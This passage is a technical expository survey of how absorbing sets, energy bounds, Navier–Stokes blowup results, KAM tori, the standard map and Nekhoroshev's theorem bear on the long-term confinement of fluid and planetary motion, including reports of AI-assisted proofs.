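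Such flows have been known for decades for periodic boundaries, but they cannot be used in a region with walls. Kostianko, Ilyin and colleagues (2025) proved the first lower bound on the attractor dimension that grows with G for a walled region, in *Multi-vortices and lower bounds on the attractor dimensions for 2D Navier-Stokes equations*. They built a flow from many widely separated copies of one unstable vortex, each of which contributes at least one unstable direction. It was hard to show that the copies do not stabilise one another, because their influence is transmitted by pressure and fades only slowly with distance.

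With N copies of the vortex, the area grows like N and |f| grows like N^(1/2), so G grows like N^(3/2). The dimension is at least N, so it grows at least as fast as G^(2/3).

| Boundary and measure of forcing | Upper bound grows like | Lower bound, for suitable forces, grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, G | G^(2/3)(log G)^(1/3) | G^(2/3) |
| No-slip walls, G | G | G^(2/3) |
| No-slip walls, G₋₁ | G₋₁ | G₋₁ |

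The quantity G₋₁ in the last row is a variant of the Grashof number that gives less weight to forces varying over short distances. Kostianko and colleagues point out that the upper bound for walled regions was already a bound in G₋₁, which earlier work had converted to G with an inequality that is very loose for such forces. The two bounds now match up to a constant in terms of G₋₁, but a large gap remains in terms of G. At G = 10⁶, the two powers of G are 10,000 and a million.

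### What a finite dimension gives a forecaster

Robinson presents a theorem of Hunt and Kaloshin that if an attractor has finite dimension d, then for any whole number k above 2d, almost every choice of k linear measurements distinguishes all the states on it. An older result by Foias and Temam concerns velocities measured at fixed points, as by a network of weather stations. If the points are close enough together, and the velocities of two flows on the attractor converge to each other at all of them over time, then the flows converge to each other everywhere.

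Both results concern identifying a state from data, not forecasting it. Clark, Tarra and Berera (2020), in *Chaos and information in two dimensional turbulence*, simulated two-dimensional turbulence with added damping of the largest eddies and found attractor dimensions from about 20 to about 850. In one run, the dimension was 158 and 68 Lyapunov exponents were positive. A small volume of uncertainty in those 68 expanding directions grows by a factor of about 2,600 per time unit. One positive exponent is enough to make forecasts eventually fail, as in the three-variable Lorenz system.

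A finite dimension also doesn't mean that well-behaved ordinary differential equations could replace the fluid. One can label each state on the attractor with its k measurements and write a rule for how those numbers change. But Zelik explains that the theory guarantees only that this rule is Hölder continuous, meaning that a change of size ε in the measurements may alter their rate of change by as much as a multiple of ε^α, with α below 1. If α is ½, a change of one millionth could alter the rate by about a thousandth. The rule dx/dt = √|x|, the earlier example of non-unique solutions, is of this type. The reduced equations may therefore allow several futures from the same state, even though the fluid has only one. Zelik also cites equations whose attractors have finite dimension but whose solutions behave in ways that smooth ordinary differential equations do not allow, such as converging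 to a cycle faster than any exponential.

### The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation

In the Navier–Stokes equations, viscosity damps every wave and the energy comes from outside. The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has no outside force at all, and its own linear part supplies the energy:

u_t + u u_x + u_xx + u_xxxx = 0.

Subscripts denote derivatives, and u has period L in x and zero average. Multiplying by u and integrating removes the nonlinear term, as before, and leaves

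½ d|u|²/dt = |u_x|² − |u_xx|².

For a single wave A sin(kx), the right-hand side is (k² − k⁴)|u|², which is positive whenever k is below 1, however large the amplitude A. Waves longer than 2π therefore gain energy, and for a period of L = 1,000, 159 of the allowed wavelengths are that long. The nonlinear term creates no energy, but it steepens the long waves, which transfers their energy to shorter waves that the fourth derivative damps. This transfer is the physical reason to expect bounded solutions, but the energy identity does not capture it because the nonlinear term has dropped out.

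The Lorenz equations present the same difficulty in miniature. At the standard parameters x² + y² + z² can increase arbitrarily far from the origin, for example at x = y, z = 0. Moving the centre to z = 38 solved the problem. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation the centre has to move to a whole function φ(x), which gives the Lyapunov functional |u − φ|². (A functional is a function whose input is itself a function.) Bronski and Gambill (2006), in *Uncertainty estimates and $L_2$ bounds for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation*, give the calculation:

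½ d|u − φ|²/dt = ∫ ( u_x² − u_xx² − ½φ_x u² ) dx + ∫ ( φ_xx u_xx − φ_x u_x ) dx.

The new term −½φ_x u² removes energy wherever φ slopes upward. Since φ is periodic, it must also slope downward somewhere, and the term adds energy there. Bronski and Gambill make φ rise steadily over almost the whole period and drop back over a very short interval. They first treat odd solutions, those with u(−x) = −u(x). These are always zero at x = 0, so they place the drop there, where it can contain little of u².

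A rough balance gives the best width w for the drop. The climb raises φ by an amount proportional to L, so the slope of the drop is about L/w. If u is large inside the drop, it must bend sharply, and the term −u_xx² then removes energy at a rate of order 1/w⁴. This damping outweighs the effect of the slope as long as L/w is smaller than 1/w⁴, up to constants, so w can be at most about L^(−1/3). A narrower drop also works, but the radius of the ball grows with |φ_xx|, which is about L/w^(3/2), so the best w is the largest one allowed. With w = L^(−1/3), the radius is proportional to L^(3/2).

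For a suitable φ, the calculation gives d|u − φ|²/dt ≤ −λ|u|² + M², with λ positive and M fixed. When |u| is large, the negative term dominates, so there is an absorbing ball, as for the Lorenz equations. For solutions that are not odd, φ shifts along x as the solution evolves, a technique that Collet, Eckmann, Epstein and Stubbe introduced in 1993.

Nicolaenko, Scheurer and Temam found the first ball of this kind in 1985, for odd solutions, with radius proportional to L^(5/2). The table shows how the exponent fell. Its last column leaves out constant factors, so it shows only how fast each bound grows with L.

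| Bound on \|u\| at late times | Exponent of L | Power of L at L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nicolaenko, Scheurer and Temam, 1985 | 5/2 | 32 million |
| Collet, Eckmann, Epstein and Stubbe, 1993 | 8/5 | 63,000 |
| Bronski and Gambill, 2006 | 3/2 | 32,000 |
| Ingimarson and colleagues, 2026 | 5/6 | 316 |
| Conjectured | 1/2 | 32 |

The conjecture is that energy per unit length does not depend on domain size. Goluskin and Fantuzzi (2018) write in *Bounds on mean energy in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation computed using semidefinite programming* that, as the period increases, simulations show higher-dimensional chaos, but nobody has reported solutions whose energy density keeps growing.

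The shifted-energy method probably cannot prove a bound with an exponent below 3/2. Bronski and Gambill report an argument by Ralf Wittenberg, who added a small term γu to the equation and found steady solutions whose norm grows like L^(3/2). The shifted-energy proof also applies to this modified equation, so it cannot give a smaller exponent for either one. Goluskin and Fantuzzi report that searching for the best φ by computer improved the bounds but not the exponent. In 2005, Giacomelli and Otto used a different method to get slightly below L^(3/2), treating the equation as a perturbed version of a simpler one that forms shocks.

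Ingimarson, Kukavica and Xu (2026), in *An $L^{5/6}$ bound for the periodic Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation*, obtained the exponent 5/6 by using damping from the nonlinear term. Otto had reached this exponent in 2009, up to a logarithm, but only for a long-time average. They differentiated the equation in x and multiplied by |u_x|, so that the nonlinear term produced damping proportional to |u_x|³. For large slopes, this damping outweighs the quadratic term |u_x|² that injects energy. Used directly, this approach brings in higher derivatives that the energy identity cannot control, so they first smoothed u, averaged over many smoothing scales, and added the resulting quantity to |u|² as a correction. The corrected energy always lies between 7/8 and 9/8 of |u|², so a bound on one gives a bound on the other. They used ChatGPT 6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 for help with the mathematical arguments and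 the writing.

Their theorem is

|u(t)| ≤ CL^(5/6) + CL^(3/2)/t,

where C is the same constant for all solutions and all L. The starting size does not appear in it. In the Navier–Stokes estimate, a flow that starts further out may take longer to reach the ball, though only logarithmically so. Here every smooth solution is inside a ball of radius 2CL^(5/6) by time L^(2/3), which is 100 time units when L = 1,000, no matter how much energy it had at the start.

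## Bounded energy with unbounded velocity in the Navier–Stokes equations

In three dimensions, the energy estimate still bounds |u|, but the estimate that bounds the gradient |∇u| in two dimensions fails. For decades nobody knew whether a better argument could bound the gradient. Two proofs in 2026 showed that no such bound holds in general, because the velocity of a three-dimensional flow can blow up, meaning it becomes infinite in finite time, while the energy stays bounded.

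### The energy inequality and Leray's weak solutions

The energy calculation needs only ∇·u = 0, so it is the same in three dimensions as in two:

½ d|u|²/dt + ν|∇u|² = ∫ f·u dx ≤ |f||u|.

Dropping the viscous term and dividing by |u| gives d|u|/dt ≤ |f|. If the fluid starts at rest, |u(t)| is therefore at most F(t), the integral of |f| from time 0 to t. Putting this back into the first line and integrating gives

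|u(t)|² + 2ν ∫₀ᵗ |∇u|² ds ≤ F(t)².

This inequality limits both the kinetic energy at each moment and the total energy that viscosity has removed so far.

The calculation assumes that the flow is smooth. In 1934 Jean Leray constructed solutions that exist for all time without this assumption. They are weak solutions, which satisfy the equations only after testing against smooth divergence-free functions (*Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, 2026). Testing means multiplying by such a function and integrating by parts, which moves the derivatives off u, so u need not be smooth.

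Leray's solutions are limits of smooth approximations and satisfy the energy balance only as an inequality, because energy can move into finer and finer waves and vanish in the limit. For example, the waves sin(nx)/√π from the last section each have norm 1, but the integral of the nth wave against any fixed smooth function tends to zero as n grows.

uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean* contains machine-checked proofs that these solutions exist for all time, both in a periodic box and in unbounded space. It makes no claim that they are smooth or unique. Uniqueness is a real difficulty. Albritton, Brué and Colombo constructed different weak solutions of Leray's type with the same force and the same start from rest, although their force is singular at the initial time.

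### Why the energy bound is weak at small scales

Write y for |∇u|². Without a force, the standard estimate in three dimensions is dy/dt ≤ Cy³, where C depends on the viscosity. The equation dy/dt = Cy³ has the solution

y = (2C(T − t))^(−1/2),

which becomes infinite at time T. The energy inequality limits the integral of y over time, but this solution has a finite integral up to T, so the inequality does not exclude it.

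In three dimensions, a limit on energy does little to prevent small, fast motion, because the energy required falls as the motion becomes smaller and faster. If u(x, t) solves the equations without a force, so does λu(λx, λ²t) for any positive λ. For large λ, this is a smaller, faster copy of the same flow, with the square of the speed increased by a factor of λ². In two dimensions, the area falls by the same factor, so the copy has the same energy as the original. In three dimensions, the volume falls by a factor of λ³, so the copy has only 1/λ of the energy.

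In *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, Tao (2014) replaced the nonlinear term with an averaged version that obeys the energy identity and essentially all the same upper bounds, then constructed solutions that blow up. A proof of smoothness for the true equations therefore cannot rely on the energy identity and those upper bounds alone. The true nonlinear term may still have some finer property that prevents blowup.

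### A blowup under a smooth force

Bounded kinetic energy does not guarantee bounded velocity in the Navier–Stokes equations, at least when a force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (September 2026) proves that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region of space and a bounded interval of time, that drives a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time. The fluid moves smoothly until time 1 and its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its maximum speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches. Any other smooth solution that starts from rest with the same force and has bounded energy must match this one before time 1, so no such solution can continue past that time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

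Every smooth incompressible flow solves the Navier–Stokes equations for some force, which can be found by adding up the other terms. The hard part is keeping that sum smooth while the individual terms go to infinity.

The flow that OpenAI constructed is a shrinking vortex in which fluid spirals in towards an axis and leaves along it in both directions. Without friction, a ring of fluid would keep its angular momentum, so halving its radius would double its speed around the axis. Viscosity carries some of the angular momentum back out, but the speed still rises. The vortex has to join a slower outer flow at the edge of its core, and there the vortex alone would require an unbounded force. The construction therefore adds rings of fine ripples. An exponentially small force starts each ripple, and the shear of the vortex amplifies it. The momentum the ripples carry cancels the singular part of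 the required force, and further corrections remove the remaining singular terms. At the point where the speed becomes infinite, the outside force fades to zero faster than any power of the time remaining.

Let τ = 1 − t be the time left, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core's volume is proportional to its radius squared times its height, and the core's energy is proportional to its volume times its speed squared. The last column of the table uses h = 0.005.

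| Property of the core | Varies like | Change when τ becomes a million times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 1,000 times smaller |
| Height | τ^(1/2−h) | 933 times smaller |
| Volume | τ^(3/2−h) | 933 million times smaller |
| Speed | τ^(−1/2−h) | 1,072 times larger |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2−3h) | 813 times smaller |
| Rate of energy loss to viscosity | τ^(−1/2−3h) | 1,230 times larger |

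The core's energy tends to zero because the volume shrinks faster than the square of the speed grows. The rate of viscous loss becomes infinite, but its exponent is above −1, so the total loss up to time 1 is finite. Both facts are consistent with the energy inequality, which holds throughout the blowup and which OpenAI used to prove that the energy of the whole flow stays bounded.

The lengthening vortex changes shape extremely slowly, although OpenAI's announcement compares it to spaghetti. The ratio of its height to its radius grows like τ^(−h), so τ has to shrink by a factor of more than 10^100 for the ratio to increase tenfold.

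### A blowup with no force

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that a smooth flow can also blow up without an outside force. In this case the energy can only fall, so |u| never exceeds its initial value.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines the strategy. Alpöge and Buckmaster first built an approximate solution numerically. It is discretely self-similar, meaning the flow repeats its shape at a sequence of ever smaller scales. By the scaling rule above, a repetition λ times smaller is λ times faster and has 1/λ of the energy. They then used rigorous perturbation theory to show that an exact solution lies near the approximate one. Tao calls the general strategy clear but says the paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof.

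Both theorems have proofs in Lean. For the forced case, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean code establishes the theorem but does not follow OpenAI's written argument at every step. One lemma in the written argument bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input, whereas the corresponding Lean result uses five. Another estimate differs in both form and proof. Bastounis and colleagues point out that a reader who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the written argument therefore cannot rely on the Lean check for it, though they do not say that the argument is wrong. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) gives a self-contained version of the argument with a simpler vortex and ripples.

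### What a bound on energy controls

In the Lorenz system, a bound on V limits x, y and z separately, because V is a sum of three squares. A velocity field has infinitely many wave amplitudes, so its velocity can be unbounded even when its energy is finite. Suppose the nth cosine wave has amplitude 1/n. The squares of the amplitudes add up to about 1.64, so the energy is finite. At x = 0 every wave is at its peak, so the velocity there is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

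If the velocity is a sum of N waves, its value at any point is at most √N times the square root of the sum of the squared amplitudes. A simulation with a fixed number of waves that respects the energy balance therefore cannot blow up, even if the exact equations do. A bounded simulation is no evidence that the exact flow is bounded, because the factor √N grows without limit as the resolution increases.

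A correctly proved guarantee can therefore leave the dangerous quantity uncontrolled. If the hazard is high speed, a bound on energy limits only how much fluid can be moving fast. When the squared L² norm |u|² is at most M², the region where the speed exceeds s has a volume of at most M²/s². For M² = 1 in metres and seconds, speeds above 100 metres per second are confined to a tenth of a litre, and speeds above 1,000 to one cubic centimetre. The permitted volume never reaches zero, however high the speed, so limiting the speed itself requires a different inequality.

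For some flows such an inequality exists. In a periodic box without a force, viscous damping improves the estimate for y = |∇u|² to

dy/dt ≤ −νλ₁y + Cy³.

The right-hand side is negative whenever y² is below νλ₁/C. The set of flows that satisfy this bound is therefore invariant, and every smooth flow that starts in it stays smooth for all time.

The blowups do not affect the two-dimensional theory, and Leray's solutions still obey the energy bound. In a periodic box with a steady force, these solutions also still enter an absorbing ball in the L² norm. In OpenAI's periodic version of the blowup, the force eventually stops, and the energy of a Leray solution then decays exponentially to zero. Yet the speed becomes infinite at time 1, which the energy bound does not rule out. Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg proved that, for weak solutions that satisfy a local form of the energy inequality, the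 singular points in space and time are too sparse to fill a curve, though they may still be isolated points.

A general theory of global attractors made of smooth solutions is now impossible, because it would require every smooth starting state to have a smooth future under every smooth force. The periodic version of OpenAI's theorem gives a time-varying force for which this fails, and Alpöge and Buckmaster prove that it also fails with zero force. An attractor in a weaker sense is still possible. George Sell developed a theory of weak global attractors for the three-dimensional equations by treating the evolution as multivalued, so that one state may have several futures, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall in *$(H^2, H^3)$-global attractors and finite-dimensionality*.

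### Calmed equations

Another way to recover an attractor is to change the equations. In the Navier–Stokes equations the velocity u carries itself along through the term (u·∇)u. The calmed equations replace the carrying velocity with a capped one, for example

ζ(u) = u/(1 + ε|u|),

where ε is a small positive number. At speeds far below 1/ε the cap makes almost no difference, and however large u becomes, ζ(u) never exceeds 1/ε.

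The energy estimate survives the change. The new term, multiplied by u, equals u·∇Φ, where Φ is a function of the speed alone. Its integral is zero because ∇·u = 0, just as for the original term. Liu and colleagues obtain an absorbing ball of radius √2|f|/(νλ₁) for a steady force. A flow that starts with norm |u₀| is inside by the time

t₀ = (1/(νλ₁)) ln( (νλ₁|u₀|/|f|)² ),

or from the start if this number is negative.

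The gradient estimate, which fails for the original equations, now works as well. With y = |∇u|² again, it becomes

dy/dt ≤ (C/ε²)y + C|f|².

The dangerous y³ has become a plain multiple of y. After t₀ the energy estimate also gives a number I such that the integral of y over any unit of time is at most I. Every such interval must contain a moment when y itself is at most I, and from then until the end of the interval y can rise by no more than CI/ε² + C|f|². From time t₀ + 1 on, therefore,

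y ≤ (1 + C/ε²)I + C|f|².

This is the missing bound on the gradient. It leads to a global attractor, which Liu and colleagues prove has finite dimension.

The bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so it gives no bound for the original equations. Enlow, Larios and Wu showed in *Calmed 3D Navier-Stokes Equations* (2023) that calmed solutions converge to smooth solutions of the original equations for as long as those exist. Under OpenAI's periodic force, each calmed flow passes time 1 without a singularity. But as ε tends to zero, the highest speed in the calmed flow has to grow without limit, because the calmed flow must match the true flow up to times ever closer to 1.

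### Real fluids near the singularity

No real fluid reaches infinite speed. OpenAI notes that the singularity marks a breakdown of the equations as a description of the fluid, after which one would have to follow the individual particles. The scaling gives a rough idea of when this happens. These estimates are for a fluid as viscous as water that blows up after one second, and they ignore constant factors that could change the figures considerably. A trillionth of a second before the singularity, the core has a radius of about a nanometre, only a few water molecules across. The speed is about 1,100 metres per second, not far below the speed of sound in water, which is about 1,500. At that speed the water's density is no longer constant, and so few molecules do not behave as a continuous medium. The equations therefore stop describing the water before the speed becomes infinite, but the speed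 is already dangerously high by then, even though the energy has stayed within its bound.

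## Conserved quantities and invariant tori

Every absorbing set described so far has depended on friction or viscosity, but planets move almost without friction. Laskar (2014), in *Michel Hénon and the Stability of the Solar System*, estimates that tides would need about 10¹⁵ billion years to make Jupiter's orbit circular. Proofs about systems with so little friction rely on quantities that the motion conserves or nearly conserves.

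### What conserved energy confines

The equations of a frictionless system come from a Hamiltonian, a function H(q, p) of positions q and momenta p that usually equals the energy:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Each degree of freedom consists of a position and its momentum, so a system with n degrees of freedom has a phase space of 2n dimensions. Hamilton's equations and the chain rule give dH/dt = 0, so each trajectory stays on an energy surface, the set of states with the same H. The equations also preserve volume in phase space. This rules out an absorbing set, because a set of starting states with a larger volume could never fit inside it.

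Conserved energy can still confine the motion. In 1964 Michel Hénon and Carl Heiles studied a star moving in a simplified galaxy, with potential energy

U = ½(x² + y²) + x²y − y³/3.

This U has a well at the origin, and the lowest ways out are three saddle points, where U = 1/6. Kinetic energy is never negative, so a star with total energy 1/8 can never be where U exceeds 1/8. If it starts in the well, it stays there forever. If its total energy is above 1/6, energy conservation no longer prevents escape.

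In a planetary system, one planet can gain the energy that another loses. In suitable units, a planet of mass m has energy of about −m/(2a), where a is half the long axis of its orbit, and it can escape once its energy reaches zero. If Saturn's mass is 1, Jupiter's is 3.34. In Earth–Sun distances, a is 5.20 for Jupiter and 9.58 for Saturn, so their energies are −0.321 and −0.052, a total of −0.373. If Jupiter's orbit shrank to a = 4.47, Jupiter's energy would equal that total, leaving Saturn with zero energy and able to escape. Conservation of angular momentum also permits this. A proof that Saturn stays confined therefore needs more than these two conserved quantities, although the calculation does not show that Saturn will escape.

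### Integrable systems, resonances and the Diophantine condition

An integrable system has as many independent conserved quantities as degrees of freedom, and these quantities must also satisfy a compatibility condition. For example, two springs that do not interact each conserve their own energy, and each traces a circle in its own phase plane. Together, the two circles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In an integrable system with n degrees of freedom, bounded motion stays on n-dimensional tori.

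The action variables I₁, …, Iₙ specify the torus, and n angles φ specify the position on it. For a spring, the action is the area inside its circle divided by 2π. The actions stay constant, and the angles advance at fixed frequencies ω(I). Planets that did not attract one another would form such a system. Real planets do attract one another, which adds a small perturbation:

H = h(I) + μR(I, φ).

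Here μ is about 10⁻³, roughly Jupiter's mass divided by the Sun's. The actions now change, and the question is how far.

R is a sum of waves in the angles. The wave cos(k·φ), where k is a list of integers, pushes the actions back and forth as the angles advance. To a first approximation, the size of this swing is proportional to μ/(k·ω). If k·ω = 0, the frequencies are in resonance, the pushes never cancel, and the formula divides by zero. If k·ω is small but not zero, the swing can be large and slow. Five orbits of Jupiter take 59.3 years and two orbits of Saturn take 58.9, so one of these waves takes about 900 years to complete a cycle. Laskar recounts that Halley had to add a steady drift to the calculated motions of both planets, and that Laplace later showed the drift was part of a long oscillation.

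The Diophantine condition keeps these divisors from becoming small too quickly. Celletti, Dogkas and Guido (2026), in *Effective stability estimates close to resonances with applications to rotational dynamics*, write it as

|k·ω| ≥ C/|k|^τ for every k other than zero,

where |k| is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, C is positive and τ is at least n − 1. If R is analytic, meaning that convergent power series represent it, its waves weaken exponentially as |k| grows. They therefore weaken faster than the divisors shrink.

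Most frequencies satisfy the condition, even though resonances occur at fractions and there is a fraction arbitrarily close to any number. If we remove all frequency ratios between 0 and 1 that lie within C/q³ of any fraction p/q, the total length removed is at most 2C(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3C, because there are q such fractions for each q, counting 0 and 1 as half each. With C = 0.01, at least 96.7% of the ratios remain.

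### The KAM theorem

Andrey Kolmogorov, Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser showed between 1954 and 1963 that tori with Diophantine frequencies survive small perturbations. Arnold's version, which Laskar reproduces, concerns an analytic Hamiltonian H = H₀(I) + H₁(I, φ) for which the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives ∂²H₀/∂Iᵢ∂Iⱼ is not identically zero. For every κ > 0 there is then an M > 0 such that, if |H₁| ≤ M (at nearby complex values of the angles as well as real ones):

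- invariant n-dimensional tori fill all but a fraction κ of the volume;
- each of them lies within κ of a torus of the unperturbed system;
- the motion on each is quasi-periodic, a combination of n fixed frequencies.

The determinant condition makes the frequencies change with the actions. A spring does not meet it, since its frequency is the same at every amplitude. A resonant force ε cos t on a spring of frequency 1 makes its amplitude grow like εt/2, however small ε is. A pendulum's frequency falls as its swings grow, so it moves out of phase with the force. The perturbation must also be Hamiltonian, so the theorem does not apply to a spring with an added force εy, where y is its velocity. That force makes the spring's energy grow roughly like e^(εt).

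Kolmogorov's method fixes a Diophantine frequency vector ω and uses repeated changes of coordinates to find the torus with those frequencies. Each change leaves an error roughly the square of the previous one, for instance 10⁻³, then 10⁻⁶, then 10⁻¹². The errors shrink fast enough to outweigh the amplification caused by small divisors.

Chaos appears in the gaps between the surviving tori, around the resonances. Hénon and Heiles saw this in simulations by marking a point each time the star crossed a chosen plane. At energy 1/8, the points from some trajectories lay on smooth curves, which are slices through tori, while the points from others were scattered over the areas in between.

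Gelfreich and Vieiro note in *Nekhoroshev theory and discrete averaging* (2024) that the gaps between the tori are dense. Some states arbitrarily close to a torus lie on no torus, so no measurement of finite accuracy can establish that a real system is on one. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) concludes from this that an arbitrarily small change can turn a permanently stable solution into a chaotic one.

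### Why two degrees of freedom are special

An invariant torus can still confine the chaotic trajectories around it if it divides the energy surface into an inside and an outside. To do this, it must have exactly one dimension fewer than the energy surface. A closed curve, for example, can divide a plane but not three-dimensional space.

| Degrees of freedom | Dimension of energy surface | Dimension of torus | Does a torus divide the surface? |
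|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | No |
| n | 2n − 1 | n | Only if n = 2 |

With two degrees of freedom, a chaotic trajectory between two tori can never cross either of them, because only one trajectory runs through each state. Its actions therefore stay within the gap for ever. (For tori to fill most of each energy surface, the ratio of the two frequencies has to vary along the surface, which is a slightly different condition from Arnold's.)

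Gelfreich and Vieiro explain that with three or more degrees of freedom, the gaps between the tori join into one connected set. A chaotic trajectory may then travel far from its starting actions, which is called Arnold diffusion. Jupiter and Saturn moving around the Sun in three dimensions have four degrees of freedom even after conservation of angular momentum removes some, so their tori cannot confine a neighbouring trajectory.

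### The standard map

The standard map is the usual test case for two degrees of freedom. Imagine a freely turning rod that receives a kick once per unit of time. If x is its angle and p its angular momentum, then from one kick to the next

p′ = p + K sin x, x′ = x + p′,

where K is the strength of the kick. The rod has one degree of freedom, and the timing of the kicks supplies the second. Its states form a cylinder, with x running around it and p along it. According to Chirikov and Shepelyansky (2008), in *Chirikov standard map*, the same equations describe particles in accelerators and magnetic traps, and a close relative describes Halley's comet.

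At K = 0 the momentum never changes, and each circle around the cylinder is an invariant curve. For small K, most of these curves survive in a slightly bent form, by the KAM theorem. One surviving curve is enough to confine every trajectory. The map is the same at p and p + 2π, so the curve has copies at intervals of 2π, and each trajectory stays between two neighbouring copies. The map also keeps the points of a curve in their order around the cylinder, so the momentum varies by less than 2π along the curve. The momentum of a trajectory therefore never changes by more than 4π, about 12.6.

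Boris Chirikov made a simple estimate of the K at which this confinement ends. Near p = 0 the rod behaves like a pendulum, and the resonance there reaches up to p = 2√K. The next resonance, around p = 2π, reaches down equally far. They touch when 4√K = 2π, which gives K = π²/4, about 2.5. The true threshold is lower, because smaller resonances fill the space between the large ones. Refinements lower the estimate to about 1.2.

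In computations, the last curve to break advances by the golden fraction (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, of a turn per kick. This number is especially hard to approximate by fractions. Figueras, Haro and Luque (2016), in *Rigorous computer assisted application of KAM theory*, list most of the results below and prove the one at 0.9716.

| Kick strength K | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.029 | Proof that the golden curve exists (Herman) |
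| Below 0.68 | Computer-assisted proof that it exists |
| Up to 0.91 | Computer-assisted proof that it exists |
| 0.9716 | Computer-assisted proof that it exists |
| About 0.971635 | Numerical estimate of where it breaks |
| 0.9718 | Proof that no curve around the cylinder exists |
| Above 63/64, about 0.984 | Proof that none exists for any such K |

The proof at K = 0.9716 starts from a curve found by an ordinary numerical method and stored as 8,388,608 wave coefficients. Interval arithmetic then shows that the map moves this curve off itself by at most 2.74 × 10⁻⁴¹. A version of the KAM theorem guarantees a true invariant curve nearby if this error, multiplied by a large computable factor, is below 1. Here the product is at most 0.0823, and the true curve lies within 4 × 10⁻²² of the computed one. The factor grows steeply as the curve becomes less smooth near its breaking point. At K =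 0.96 the check needed 32,768 coefficients and 117 seconds, while at K = 0.9716 it took more than three hours and almost 32 gigabytes of memory.

Above the threshold, the momentum spreads like a random walk. Chirikov and Shepelyansky give the mean square change in momentum after t kicks as roughly Dt, where D is about (K − 0.9716)³/3 for K below 4 and about K²/2 for larger K. At K = 5, the momentum typically takes about 3 kicks to change by 2π. At K = 1.07, it takes more than 100,000 because the broken curves leave remnants with only narrow gaps.

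Some trajectories escape much faster than a random walk. At K = 2π, a rod that starts with x = π/2 and p = 0 gains exactly 2π of momentum at each kick. It makes a whole number of turns between kicks, so it is at the same angle for every kick and accelerates forever.

Motion below the threshold can be chaotic even though it is confined. Oliveira (2024), in *Positive topological entropy for the Standard Map*, proved that the map has some chaotic trajectories at every value of K but one, which must be K = 0, where nothing is chaotic. It is much harder to prove that chaos fills a positive area. No one had proved this for any K until OpenAI did so in 2026 for all sufficiently large K. Slijepčević (2026), in *Positivity of metric entropy of the standard map at large parameters*, then gave an explicit bound on how large K must be, but the bound is so large that its digit count itself has about 15,000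 digits. For some arbitrarily large K, the map still has islands of regular motion inside closed curves. These curves do not wind around the cylinder, so they confine only the trajectories inside them.

### From the theorem to real planets

The standard map shows how far a proved threshold can lie below the real one. The golden curve exists at K = 0.9716, but Herman's bound of 0.029 covers only 3% of that range. For planets the early bounds were far worse. In a note that he kept with a 1965 letter from Arnold, Hénon worked out from Arnold's proof that the perturbation M has to satisfy

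M < ( e/(32n² + 100n) )^(2n(8n + 24)).

The largest perturbation the theorem allows is 10⁻³³³ for two degrees of freedom and 10⁻¹¹³¹ for the four of Jupiter and Saturn. The actual perturbation is about 10⁻³. Hénon concluded that the theorem, as it stood, was of no practical use and did not demonstrate the stability of the solar system. He also reported simulations in which invariant curves survived perturbations as large as the leading term, which suggests that the tori are more robust than the proofs could show.

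Planets also fail the determinant condition. A planet attracted only by the Sun repeats the same ellipse forever, so the ellipse turns with frequency zero unless other planets act on it. Arnold found a way around this for two planets in a plane with very different orbit sizes, and later work extended the result to any number of planets in space, though only for extremely small masses. *Sun-Jupiter-Saturn System may exist* (Figueras and Haro, 2024) cites a recent computer-assisted proof for two planets in a plane that allows a planet-to-star mass ratio of about 10⁻⁸⁵, which for a star like the Sun means each planet has less than a trillionth of a trillionth of an electron's mass.

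Figueras and Haro used the real masses of Jupiter and Saturn and orbits close to the real ones, again restricting the motion to a plane. They added an artificial term that turns the ellipses at the observed rate, increased the masses step by step from zero to their actual values, and adjusted the torus until the artificial term vanished. The resulting torus satisfies the conditions of a KAM theorem numerically. This is strong evidence that a true torus exists, but they leave rigorous error bounds like those in the proof at 0.9716 to a separate paper.

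Even a complete proof would cover only planets that start exactly on the torus. This model has three degrees of freedom, so planets that start just beside the torus could still drift away from it. Nekhoroshev's theorem also covers those nearby states, but only for a finite, though very long, time.

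## Confinement for very long times and slow escape

In the 1970s Nikolai Nekhoroshev proved that in many nearly integrable systems the actions can drift only very slowly from any starting state, even one that is not on a torus.

### Nekhoroshev's theorem

The Hamiltonian is again H = h(I) + μR(I, φ), with a small perturbation μR. The actions I change at a rate proportional to μ at most, so a drift of fixed size takes a time of at least order 1/μ. Nekhoroshev improved this to an exponential. If H is analytic and h is steep, a condition explained below, then for all sufficiently small μ every trajectory satisfies

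|I(t) − I(0)| ≤ Cμ^b for all times up to T = T₀ exp(c/μ^a),

where a, b, c, C and T₀ are positive constants. If h is convex and there are n degrees of freedom, a and b can both be 1/(2n).

"Exponentially long" describes how T grows as μ shrinks, and T can still be short at a particular μ. With four degrees of freedom, 1/μ^a is 2.4 at μ = 10⁻³ and 1,000 at μ = 10⁻²⁴. If c and T₀ were both 1, the guaranteed time would be 11 units in the first case and about 10⁴³⁴ in the second.

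Without steepness the theorem can fail completely. Take

H = ½(I₁² − I₂²) + μ sin(φ₁ − φ₂)

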